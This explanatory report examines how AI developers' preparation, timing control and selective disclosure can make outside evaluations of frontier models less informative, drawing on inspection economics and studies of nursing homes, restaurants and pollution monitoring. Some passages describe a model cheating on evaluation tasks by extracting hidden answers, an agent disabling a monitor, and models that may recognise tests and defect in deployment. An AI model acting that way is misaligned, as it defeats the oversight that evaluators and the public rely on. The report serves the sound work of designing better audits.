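# How AI developers' preparation before an audit can shape evaluation results

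## How outside evaluations of AI models work, and where preparation enters

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable AI models, usually a language model that can write software, operate a computer and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many of these tests themselves. They also invite outside organisations to run some, often shortly before a model's public release, and publish a summary of what those organisations found. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The outside organisation is the evaluator, and the developer is the auditee.

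Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see very little of how developers build, test and protect their models, and that publishing more cannot fully solve this because many of the details should stay confidential. Someone independent therefore has to examine these practices on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

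That influence gives developers room to prepare. A developer that knows the date and subject of a test can use the time beforehand to repair its system or to arrange what the evaluator will see. A result obtained after preparation may therefore not describe the system in ordinary use.

### What evaluators test

Many evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or do AI research well enough to speed up the building of its successors. A model that fails such a task may lack the skill, but it may also have refused or been given poor instructions or the wrong tools. Evaluators therefore put much effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

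Developers add safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring to limit harmful use, but these get in the way of testing what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers in biology and cybersecurity received models with and without these safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, an evaluator needs the version the public will use, and acts as an attacker trying to get harmful help from it.

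Other tests examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Evaluators look for deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance on tests. For these tests, OpenAI gave several organisations access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, because a plan to underperform might be visible only there.

Company practices are the newest subject of outside evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave an outside team access to their most capable internal models. The team examined what could go wrong with AI agents used inside the companies, and the exercise was not tied to a product launch. Brundage and colleagues think auditing has to cover such internal use, because a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale.

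### Who the evaluators are

The US government's evaluator is a small division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CIO Dive reported that the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow tests before and after release. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives about eight times as much.

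Nonprofits do much of the published work. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. That is much more than the US centre's allocation. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. SecureBio tests biological knowledge, notably with a virology exam. Commercial firms also do evaluations, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio.

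Some evaluations need no cooperation from the developer. METR marks each entry in its list of model evaluations as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Of the fifteen entries, dated from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve are partnerships. The other three all concern Chinese models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR tested after their release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre, also lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In such cases the developer does not choose the version or grant access. The drawback is that the public already has the model by the time the evaluator starts.

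### One engagement, from contract to publication

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a fairly typical example of a partnership. METR's work with Anthropic over the following months provides details on some of the steps, which overlap in practice.

An outside evaluation starts with a contract, in which confidentiality terms are standard. Where no law requires an evaluation, the developer decides whether to have one and whom to ask. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield a useful signal, so the developer also judges what is useful. Payment varies. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, never makes payment depend on the result, and reports that some assessors decline it.

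The parties then scope the evaluation, agreeing on what the evaluator will examine, with what access, by which methods and with what right to publish. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) set out to assess whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not check the model against the thresholds in Anthropic's policies or assess alignment, that is, whether the model's aims match what its developers intend. After scoping, the developer knows what the evaluator will and will not examine in that engagement.

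The developer also knows in advance when a pre-deployment evaluation will take place, because it tells the evaluator when it hopes to release the model and when it can open access. A restaurant, by contrast, learns of an inspection from the inspector. METR (2026) restricts knowledge of evaluation timelines, and even of the developer's identity, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This protects the developer's plans from rivals and the press, but the developer still knows the date.

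Meanwhile the developer runs its own checks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams usually first measure whether a model crosses a danger threshold and, if it does, then add safeguards and test them. So the developer may already have a good idea of what an outsider will find. Its results also become part of the outsider's evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests on a small number of tasks. The developer decides what to measure in its own checks and, within whatever the parties agreed, what to share.

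Next, the developer gives the evaluator a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. Checkpoints from the same training run can differ in skill and behavior. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the software through which the model acts. Evaluators sometimes get other versions instead of the final one, or in addition to it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

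Testing can be brief. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model while it stays on the developer's machines. The evaluator's questions therefore pass through the developer's systems, and the developer could learn what they were unless the parties agree otherwise. OpenAI says it arranges zero data retention "where needed".

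Measurements from this stage can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the developer's preparation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error. METR did not endorse any of the three estimates. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its contemporaries, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The failed measurement therefore made the outside evaluation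 more dependent on the developer's own numbers.

Developers read the draft of an outside evaluation before publication. Brundage and colleagues think it is fair to let the company correct factual errors, provided this does not distort the conclusions. Current terms allow developers to do more than correct errors. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that, by informal understanding, they checked only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions. It also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Anthropic had a veto over the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but did not use it, and the text changed only in small ways. Sometimes the developer revises the document being reviewed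 instead. While METR (2026) was reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied a revised version, and METR published a review of each.

Outside evaluators' findings often appear in the developer's system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and risks. The developer therefore chooses the publication date and the surrounding text. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after completing a fuller assessment based on much more internal information. In the system card that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's external testing as consistent with its own view that the model's effect on AI research is in line with current trends. This is accurate but incomplete, because METR had drawn much of its evidence from Anthropic. The agreement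 is therefore weaker evidence than a match between two separate measurements would be.

### Four kinds of preparation

Preparation counts as lasting improvement when its effect remains after the evaluation ends. Suppose a developer preparing for an outside test of its filter against biological weapons questions finds a phrasing that gets past the filter, retrains it, and ships the new version to every user. The evaluator then tests the same improved filter that users have. OpenAI has documented a similar case, though the change came during the review rather than before it. Outside experts examined its method for estimating the worst an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI changed the method in response to some of their recommendations and recorded its reasons for not adopting others.

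Temporary improvement fades or gets undone after the examination. The same developer might assign extra staff to watch for misuse during the ten days of testing and then send them back to their usual jobs. The evaluator's observations would all be correct for those ten days but might not hold afterward.

Selection means showing the evaluator an unrepresentative version, sample or document without changing the rest. A developer with five candidate checkpoints could hand over the one that scored lowest on hacking and release another. Selection can also be unintentional, since an early snapshot may be the only version available when testing has to begin. In both cases, what the evaluator tested differs from what people use.

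Concealment means withholding something that would have changed the evaluator's conclusion. For example, a developer might omit from a questionnaire that one of its internal agents had disabled a monitoring system. These last few examples are hypothetical and show what the arrangements would allow. Developers can act quite differently in practice. OpenAI, for instance, told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

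Lasting improvement is one of the purposes of auditing. An upcoming audit gives a company a deadline and a reason to fix problems, and Brundage and colleagues count better safety among the benefits they expect from audits. The result also stays accurate because people go on using the repaired system. After a temporary improvement, the result describes a system that no longer exists. Selection produces an accurate result about a version other than the one people use, and concealment leads evaluators to a conclusion based on an incomplete record. In all three cases, a regulator or customer who takes the result as a description of the product will be wrong about it, and may drop precautions they would have kept without a test.

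Outside evaluators have difficulty telling these apart, partly because the model itself may be hiding its behaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. A clean result would be equally consistent with a model that behaves better and one that hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team access close to that of an employee.

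## When preparation makes a test result less informative

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, the strength of a pass as evidence that a system is good depends on how much more often good systems pass than bad ones. Some preparation narrows that gap, which makes a pass less informative. Other preparation increases the number of good systems without changing the gap, so an outsider should be more confident that a system that passes is good.

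### The value of a pass

Suppose 70% of the systems tested are sound, meaning they behave acceptably in ordinary use. Sound systems pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 665 of the 700 sound ones pass, and so do 60 of the 300 unsound ones. The probability that a system that passes is sound is therefore 665/725, or about 92%.

If the developers of unsound systems prepare in a way that helps on the test but changes nothing afterwards, and their systems now pass 80% of the time, 240 unsound systems pass. The probability that a passing system is sound then drops to 665/905, or about 73%, which is only slightly above the 70% an outsider would have assumed without a test. Handing over the best of several versions could have the same effect.

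The likelihood ratio summarises the change. It is the probability of a result if the system is sound, divided by the probability of the same result if it is unsound. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds that the system is sound are 70 to 30, or 2.33, before the test. Without preparation, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises the odds to about 11. With preparation, the ratio is 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, which raises them to only 2.8. If the ratio were 1, the result would carry no information. Preparation also makes a failure less informative. The probability that a failing system is unsound is 87% without preparation and 63% with it, because sound systems that failed by chance make up a larger share of the failures.

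These figures assume an outsider who knows that developers prepare. Someone who doesn't know will still treat a pass as 92% when it should be 73%. An informed outsider avoids this mistake but has to discount every pass, including those of developers who did nothing to make their systems look better than they are. Those developers would benefit from rules that made such preparation harder.

### Revealing quality and inducing it

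Lasting improvement instead raises the share of systems that are sound before the test. Suppose the prospect of the test leads developers to repair 240 of the 300 unsound systems, and the repairs last. Then 940 systems are sound, of which 893 pass, and 60 are unsound, of which 12 pass. The share of sound systems before the test has risen from 70% to 94%, while the likelihood ratio is still 4.75.

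| Per 1,000 systems | Sound systems that pass | Unsound systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Preparation that affects only the test | 665 | 240 | 73% |
| Lasting repair of 240 systems | 893 | 12 | 99% |

In both of the lower rows, 905 systems pass, so a regulator who saw only the pass rate could not tell the two cases apart. A regulator who thought the two explanations equally likely should estimate about an 86% chance that a passing system is sound. To improve on that estimate, the regulator would have to find out what the developers changed and whether the changes lasted, which the scores don't show.

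An audit can have two aims: to reveal quality and to improve it. In the repair case, it does much more to improve quality, since the developers made the repairs because they expected the audit. Someone who knew about the repairs would already believe that a system was sound with probability 94%, and a pass would raise that by less than five percentage points. The economics of inspection treats the two aims separately because they can call for opposite rules about what to announce and when to inspect.

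### Announcing what will be checked

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to work out when an examiner should reveal the contents of a test. Suppose, for illustration, that the police can watch ten miles of a hundred-mile road, and the fine is $200. If drivers do not know which ten miles, the expected fine for speeding on any given mile is $20. A driver who gains $10 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere. A driver who gains $50 a mile will speed everywhere, because the gain exceeds the expected fine. If the police announce their ten miles, the second driver will slow down on those ten and speed only on the other ninety.

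Keeping police locations secret works when the threat of being caught is strong enough to deter speeding along the whole road, and announcing them works when it is not. Lazear applies this to schools. He argues that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires, since a vague threat of being examined on everything may lead them to study nothing. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that police may do best with a middle course of random, intermittent bursts of heavy surveillance, and find support for this in Belgian traffic data.

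Some of this applies to AI. An evaluator with ten days of access can test only a small part of what a system does, and where no law requires the evaluation, the penalty for a poor result is mostly an unflattering report. When the threat is this weak, there is reason to publish a short list of requirements so that at least those are met. But the result then covers only the items on the list, and treating it as a verdict on the whole system is like judging a driver by the ten announced miles.

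Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, analyze a similar problem in which an AI developer can see how closely the auditor will follow up each kind of harm and puts its repair work where the scrutiny is. One example has three harms of equal size, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. When the auditor divides its attention evenly, the developer reduces each harm from 1 to 0.84. When the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that harm to 0.69 but the other two only to 0.95. Total harm, weighted by importance to society, is still lower, at 3.97 instead of 4.19. This improvement depends on the auditor focusing on the right harm, and Burnat and Davidson also give conditions under which the developer's response leaves more harm where the audit sees least.

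A developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to answer them without giving it the general property they were supposed to measure, so even the announced part of the test may no longer measure that property. The analogy with a driver who slows down on a watched stretch of road fits less well here, because the driver really is driving slowly on that stretch.

### Surprise inspections and scheduled reviews

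A fixed inspection date gives the auditee a reason to work hard just before it and relax just after. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call this "window dressing" and ask when a regulator should accept the risk. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but more effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks better of it. Inspections cost the regulator money and publicly reveal the firm's current quality. The regulator commits to an inspection policy at the start.

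Effort today pays off only if the next inspection comes before quality has changed again for other reasons. The firm keeps up full effort if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ k(r+λ)/λ

where T is the time until the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the speed at which quality turns over, and k is the cost of effort. The left side is large when an inspection is likely soon.

If r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 per year, and k = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6. On a fixed schedule, the firm's incentive to work is weakest just after an inspection, and the regulator has to return within about ten months to keep the firm working even then. The incentive is stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle. Surprise inspections at a constant rate keep the incentive exactly at the threshold, so one inspection every thirteen months on average is enough, which is almost a quarter fewer than on the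 fixed schedule.

A regulator learns less from surprise inspections than from scheduled ones, because a surprise inspection may come soon after the last visit, when there is little new to find out. Varas and colleagues find that scheduled reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information and the firm needs little incentive. If the regulator wants both to gather information and to motivate firms, the best policy is to leave each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and put the rest in a pool for random inspection at a constant rate.

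The emphasis on reputation suits AI evaluation, where outside evaluators can seldom fine anyone. The regulator's power to commit is a poor fit, because an evaluator that needs an invitation cannot promise to arrive unannounced. The date also has to remain unknown, which is easy to get wrong. In the main runs of *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), the auditor picks its rounds at random but discloses them, so the schedule is irregular but known to the auditee.

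The case for surprise audits is stronger for company practices, and for filters that a developer can adjust after release, than for the capabilities of a fixed model. Security, staffing and the monitoring of internal agents can get worse at any time, but a saved version of a model does not deteriorate after the evaluator leaves. Before a release, there may also be no finished version to test without notice.

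Predictable inspection dates may even help when a regulator relies on a firm to report its own faults. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a regulator that wants a firm both to comply and to admit when it hasn't. In that setting, compliance is highest when the regulator inspects on fixed dates and suspends the cycle while the firm admits to a fault. Evaluators of AI companies also depend on such admissions, as METR did when OpenAI told it about internal incidents.

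### Tests that an auditee can fake

In these theories of timing, inspections always find the truth. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) drops that assumption. Its motivating example is a carmaker whose software lowers emissions only during the test. The regulator designs a test and wants to approve only products that meet the standard. The manufacturer knows the design, wants approval whether or not its product meets the standard, and can secretly make the product look better at a cost that rises with the size of the deception. If faking costs nothing, every test is useless, because good and bad products are equally likely to be approved and the likelihood ratio is 1.

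When faking is costly, the regulator can respond by setting the pass mark above the legal standard. One of the paper's examples rates quality from −3 to 2, with the legal standard at 0. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and faking an improvement of size d costs γ × d/(1+d), where γ measures how expensive faking is in general. With γ = 2, the regulator sets the pass mark at 1. The manufacturer of a product at exactly 0 would then break even, because faking its way up to the mark costs 1. For any product below 0, faking costs more than approval is worth. Manufacturers of products between 0 and 1 fake the difference, so the test approves exactly the products that meet the legal standard. The drawback is that these manufacturers have to spend money on deception to get the approval they deserve.

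At γ = 1.3, even the highest possible pass mark does not deter every maker from faking. The regulator then has to approve some bad products at random, about 13% of those just below the standard, so that their makers have no reason to fake. At γ = 1, it also has to reject a fifth of the good products.

Being able to detect faking helps the regulator, even when faking takes no money or effort. Perez-Richet and Skreta analyse a case with only two quality levels, in which the manufacturer can only make low-quality products look high-quality and the regulator can see how much faking took place. The best test in this case has many grades. The lower passing grades are good enough for approval if nobody has faked, but any faking makes the regulator distrust them, so a manufacturer that fakes more high grades loses approvals for products with lower passing grades. This test gives the regulator at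 least half the benefit of knowing the products' true quality.

Preparing a special version of an AI model for an evaluator could take little engineering work. The main deterrent would be the risk of exposure through staff, internal records, or users who notice that the released model behaves differently. Protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to keep records would increase that risk, which would make test results more informative even if the tests stayed the same.

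The stricter pass mark is harder to apply to AI audits. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would fake results by making the model look less capable, so the equivalent of a stricter pass mark is to take precautions before the model reaches the level of real concern. How much earlier depends on how hard it is to fake results, which an evaluator can only guess. Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume a single scale and a decision to approve or reject, but frontier models pose many separate risks, and most outside evaluators have no power to approve anything.

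Sampling a model after release is one way to make a substitution detectable. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, describe a game in which a monitor keeps reading a deployed model's answers and checks whether they still fit a reference version. The monitor needs roughly ln(1/α)/D answers, where α is the false-alarm rate it tolerates and D measures how different the two versions' answers are. With a 1% false-alarm rate and D = 0.01, that is about 460 answers. But the monitor also needs the reference version for comparison. Anyone can have it if the model is open-weight, but the developer of a closed model would have to keep the tested version available to the evaluator.

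### When the auditee knows the scoring rule

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study an audit in which the auditee knows everything about the scoring in advance. A regulator wants to limit how much harmful material an online platform recommends to children. The regulator publishes its method, including which versions of an item count as equivalent, how a detector scores them and what average score is acceptable. The platform then chooses the passing option that serves it best.

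Platforms can exploit detectors that give different scores to content with the same meaning. "I hate women" and "I detest women" are equally hateful, but a detector might score one much lower. In the paper's constructed catalogue, one harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 in an altered form. If the audit accepts an average score of 0.20, the platform can recommend only altered harmful items and still pass.

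Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of an item the highest score that any of its equivalents receives. The platform then gains nothing by rewording items, and the harmful share in the same catalogue falls from 100% to 7.4%. The rule also guarantees the regulator that, whatever the platform does, the harmful share cannot exceed the average score divided by the lowest score of any harmful group, which here is 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the average harmful share was 100% under direct scoring, 26.6% when each group was scored by its average, and 11.6% under the highest-score rule.

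All of these catalogues are artificial, and each harmful group in them contains at least one version that the detector catches easily. If the detector missed every version of some harmful item, the guarantee would be worthless. The effect sizes are not estimates for any real platform.

The idea fits tests of AI safeguards fairly well. A developer that knows an evaluator's list of dangerous requests could train the model to refuse those exact wordings. To counter this, the evaluator could score each kind of request by the wording that gets the most harmful answer. There is more reason to score this way for AI, because attackers choose the wording of their requests and keep trying until one works, whereas a platform chooses which wording its users see. Attackers can also invent wordings that aren't on the list, so a guarantee over a fixed set of equivalent wordings covers less. Burnat and Davidson's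 main analysis also leaves out negotiation over the protocol. They only sketch what happens when a platform lobbies for a looser one, whereas AI developers routinely help set the scope of their own evaluations.

### When the AI system also behaves strategically

Unlike a car on a test bench, a capable language model might detect that it is being tested without its maker programming it to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which the evaluator tests one copy of an AI, sees whether it complies or defects, and then decides whether to deploy it. If the evaluator has designed the test well, the AI cannot tell testing from deployment.

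A test is much less informative if the AI can distinguish it from deployment. Suppose the evaluator deploys the AI only if it complies in the test. If the AI cannot tell the two situations apart, it must defect with the same probability p in both, so the chance that it passes and then defects is p(1−p), which is at most 25%. If it has to pass ten such tests, the chance is at most about 3.5%. An AI that recognises the test can comply there and defect in deployment every time. Real deployment gives an AI many chances to defect, so the 25% and 3.5% figures understate the risk, but the difference between the two cases remains large.

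A developer could prepare honestly, hand over the right model and still get an uninformative pass, because the model behaved well only while it recognised the test. This violates an assumption shared by all the inspection theories, that only the auditee has a reason to mislead the inspector. Ordinary preparation could accidentally make such a pass more likely, for instance if the developer trained the model on records of earlier evaluations or ran its own checks in the same distinctive software setup that the evaluator later used.

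## What inspections show about advance notice and predictable timing

Most inspection records describe only the days when an inspector was present. To measure the effect of advance notice, researchers need a second source of data, such as daily payroll records, satellite readings, or inspections of the same kitchen with and without a warning. Most studies with such a source find that organisations do better when they expect a check. The size of the difference varies a lot, and a randomised trial in Danish hospitals found no significant difference.

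### Nursing homes between inspections

Every US nursing home must undergo an unannounced inspection at least once every 15 months. Homes can still make a good guess at the date, because 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) studied what homes do between inspections. They built a weekly measure of effort for 2017 to 2019, mostly from payroll records of staff hours. The measure also counts how many residents are not on antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep residents quiet. They then compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle and examined the pattern alongside patients' death records for 2013 to 2019.

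Effort jumps in the week of the inspection and stays fairly high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It is then low and flat until about week 35, when it climbs as the next inspection becomes likely. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same U shape. The swings in survival are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, but they add up across a large industry. A rise in effort of one standard deviation goes with 5.4% lower mortality.

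Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission. Predicted survival hardly changed over the inspection cycle, so homes do not appear to have produced this pattern by admitting healthier patients before an inspection. Homes also raise their effort sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, which suggests they are responding to the risk of inspection.

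The first small increase in that risk raises effort more than later increases do. Spreading the same number of inspections evenly over time should therefore produce more effort in total. Gandhi and colleagues put this into a model and simulated several policies:

| Inspection policy | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Share of the regulator's uncertainty about quality removed |
|---|---|---|
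| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same number, on a fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
| Same number, at random | 978 | 54.8% |
| 25% more, current timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more, at random | 1,225 | 56.8% |

In simulations, random timing saves about as many lives as 10% more inspections would, with little loss of information. The figure was 12% in an earlier version of the paper (2025). The direction of these effects is consistent with the inspection theory of Varas and colleagues, in which surprise motivates firms but gives the regulator less information. However, the simulations assume that homes would behave as they do now during the 20 weeks of possible return visits.

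In the model, homes also lose little by waiting to prepare, because about three quarters of what effort contributes to an inspection result comes from the current week, and work done months earlier adds almost nothing. According to the estimates, half of any temporary departure from a home's usual quality disappears in about 13 weeks. By the middle of the cycle, the last inspection therefore provides little information about a home's current condition beyond how it usually compares with other homes.

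Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, looked at the days around the inspection. On the peak day, the average nursing home's nurses worked 10.2 more hours than usual between them, and its nurse assistants 6.6 more. Admissions fell by 9%. Temporary discharges rose by 4%, mostly because homes sent patients to hospital and took them back within two weeks. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspection did. Gandhi and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation for the extra staff, that homes call people in to help inspectors with tours and interviews, but this would not explain the trips to hospital.

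Inspection ratings still carry some information. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a low-rated one, because sicker patients might choose different homes. Staying in a home with an above-median rating reduced 90-day mortality by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2%. If all homes improve by a similar amount for the inspectors, their scores are all too high but their ranking stays the same. The ratings predicted mortality better among homes that added fewer staff during inspections. A family choosing between two homes can therefore use the ratings, but a regulator deciding whether a home meets a minimum standard has less reason to trust them. Developers and evaluators have the same problem as the regulator when they ask whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold.

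Hospitals also seem to behave differently during inspections. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a surprise visit by the main US accreditation body with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. According to the conclusion quoted in Credentialing Resource Center's *Heard this week* (2017), mortality was significantly lower during the weeks of the visits, especially at major teaching hospitals.

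### Restaurants with an hour's warning

Hotels, casinos and shopping malls often contain several restaurants, and a health inspector may check more than one of them on the same trip. The first inspection is a surprise, but the other restaurants may hear that an inspector is in the building and have time to tidy up. A researcher can measure how much a warning changes the results by comparing the same restaurant's surprise inspections with those it was warned about.

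*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) examines the effect of advance notice using 9,545 inspections in Los Angeles County. When several establishments at one site are inspected on the same day, the first inspection can alert the others. The county's data included dates but not times, so Makofske could only compare days when an establishment received the sole inspection at its site with days when it was one of several. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on the solo days, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. The true effect is probably larger, because the first establishment inspected on each shared day had no warning either.

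Las Vegas avoids that problem because it records when each inspection starts. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants there between 2014 and 2020. Restaurants that were not the first inspected at a site had an average of 84 minutes' warning after the inspector arrived. When the same restaurants were inspected first, they received 21% more demerits, an average of about 6.9 compared with 5.7 when warned. Inspectors also cited them for 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly tied to foodborne illness.

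Makofske then separated violations by how quickly a restaurant could fix them. Some are procedural, such as poor handwashing, which staff can correct as soon as a manager reminds them. Inspectors found 26% more of these when the visit was a surprise. For problems that a restaurant can't fix in an hour and a half, such as mice or a refrigerator that needs replacing, the difference was about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

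This split makes other explanations less likely. A tired inspector would presumably miss both kinds of fault, but the gap appears mainly in faults that staff can fix quickly. The gap also remains when Makofske limits the warned inspections to those that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift, and when he accounts for each restaurant's previous score, in case inspectors go first to the places they suspect. He suggests sending several inspectors to a site together to surprise more restaurants without the expense of separate trips.

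### Air pollution on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air monitoring sites measure particle pollion only once every six days, because this costs about half as much as measuring daily. It publishes each year's monitoring calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these sites every day, including the five days out of six when the monitors were off.

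Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, and it did not differ among the unmonitored days. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a site shut down a monitor that ran every sixth day. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause.

The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. The readings were therefore least representative where regulators most needed to rely on them. A county that breaks the limit can face tighter rules for its factories and lose federal highway money.

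The satellite data do not show who cut back. Local governments probably helped, because on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can slow down for a day. Some local agencies may also have strategically switched off their monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of this and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

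### Announced visits that did little harm, or some good

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a randomised trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Each hospital received the date of a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and assumed the survey would take place in the two days before it. The surveyors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. They checked 113 indicators of quality and safety in different departments, which gave 16,202 usable measurements.

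The hospitals inspected without notice met the standard in 96.0% of measurements, and those given notice met it in 96.5%. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better for the hospitals inspected without notice. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that surprise visits find more faults. A five-point gap, which Ehlers and colleagues had planned for, is also very unlikely given these results.

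The trial contradicts the Las Vegas result less than it first appears to. In Las Vegas, the relative effect on demerits was 21%. Only 3.5% of measurements at the warned hospitals revealed a fault, so 21% more faults would have been a difference of about 0.7 percentage points, which is close to what the trial found and well within its margin of error.

The warned hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Managers annoyed by the burden of accreditation may have decided not to prepare at all, though Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm rumours of this. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence about notice when nothing depends on the result, but much weaker evidence about inspections that can lead to a hospital losing its accreditation. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice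 Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (2026), all Australian hospitals must now accept assessments at short notice, which might mean 48 hours.

Announced visits may have made restaurants in Minneapolis safer. In 2002 the city began a programme in which an inspector made an appointment, interviewed the person in charge about that restaurant's food risks, and then inspected the restaurant. An unannounced inspection followed within a year. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) examined 1,314 inspections from before and after the programme started.

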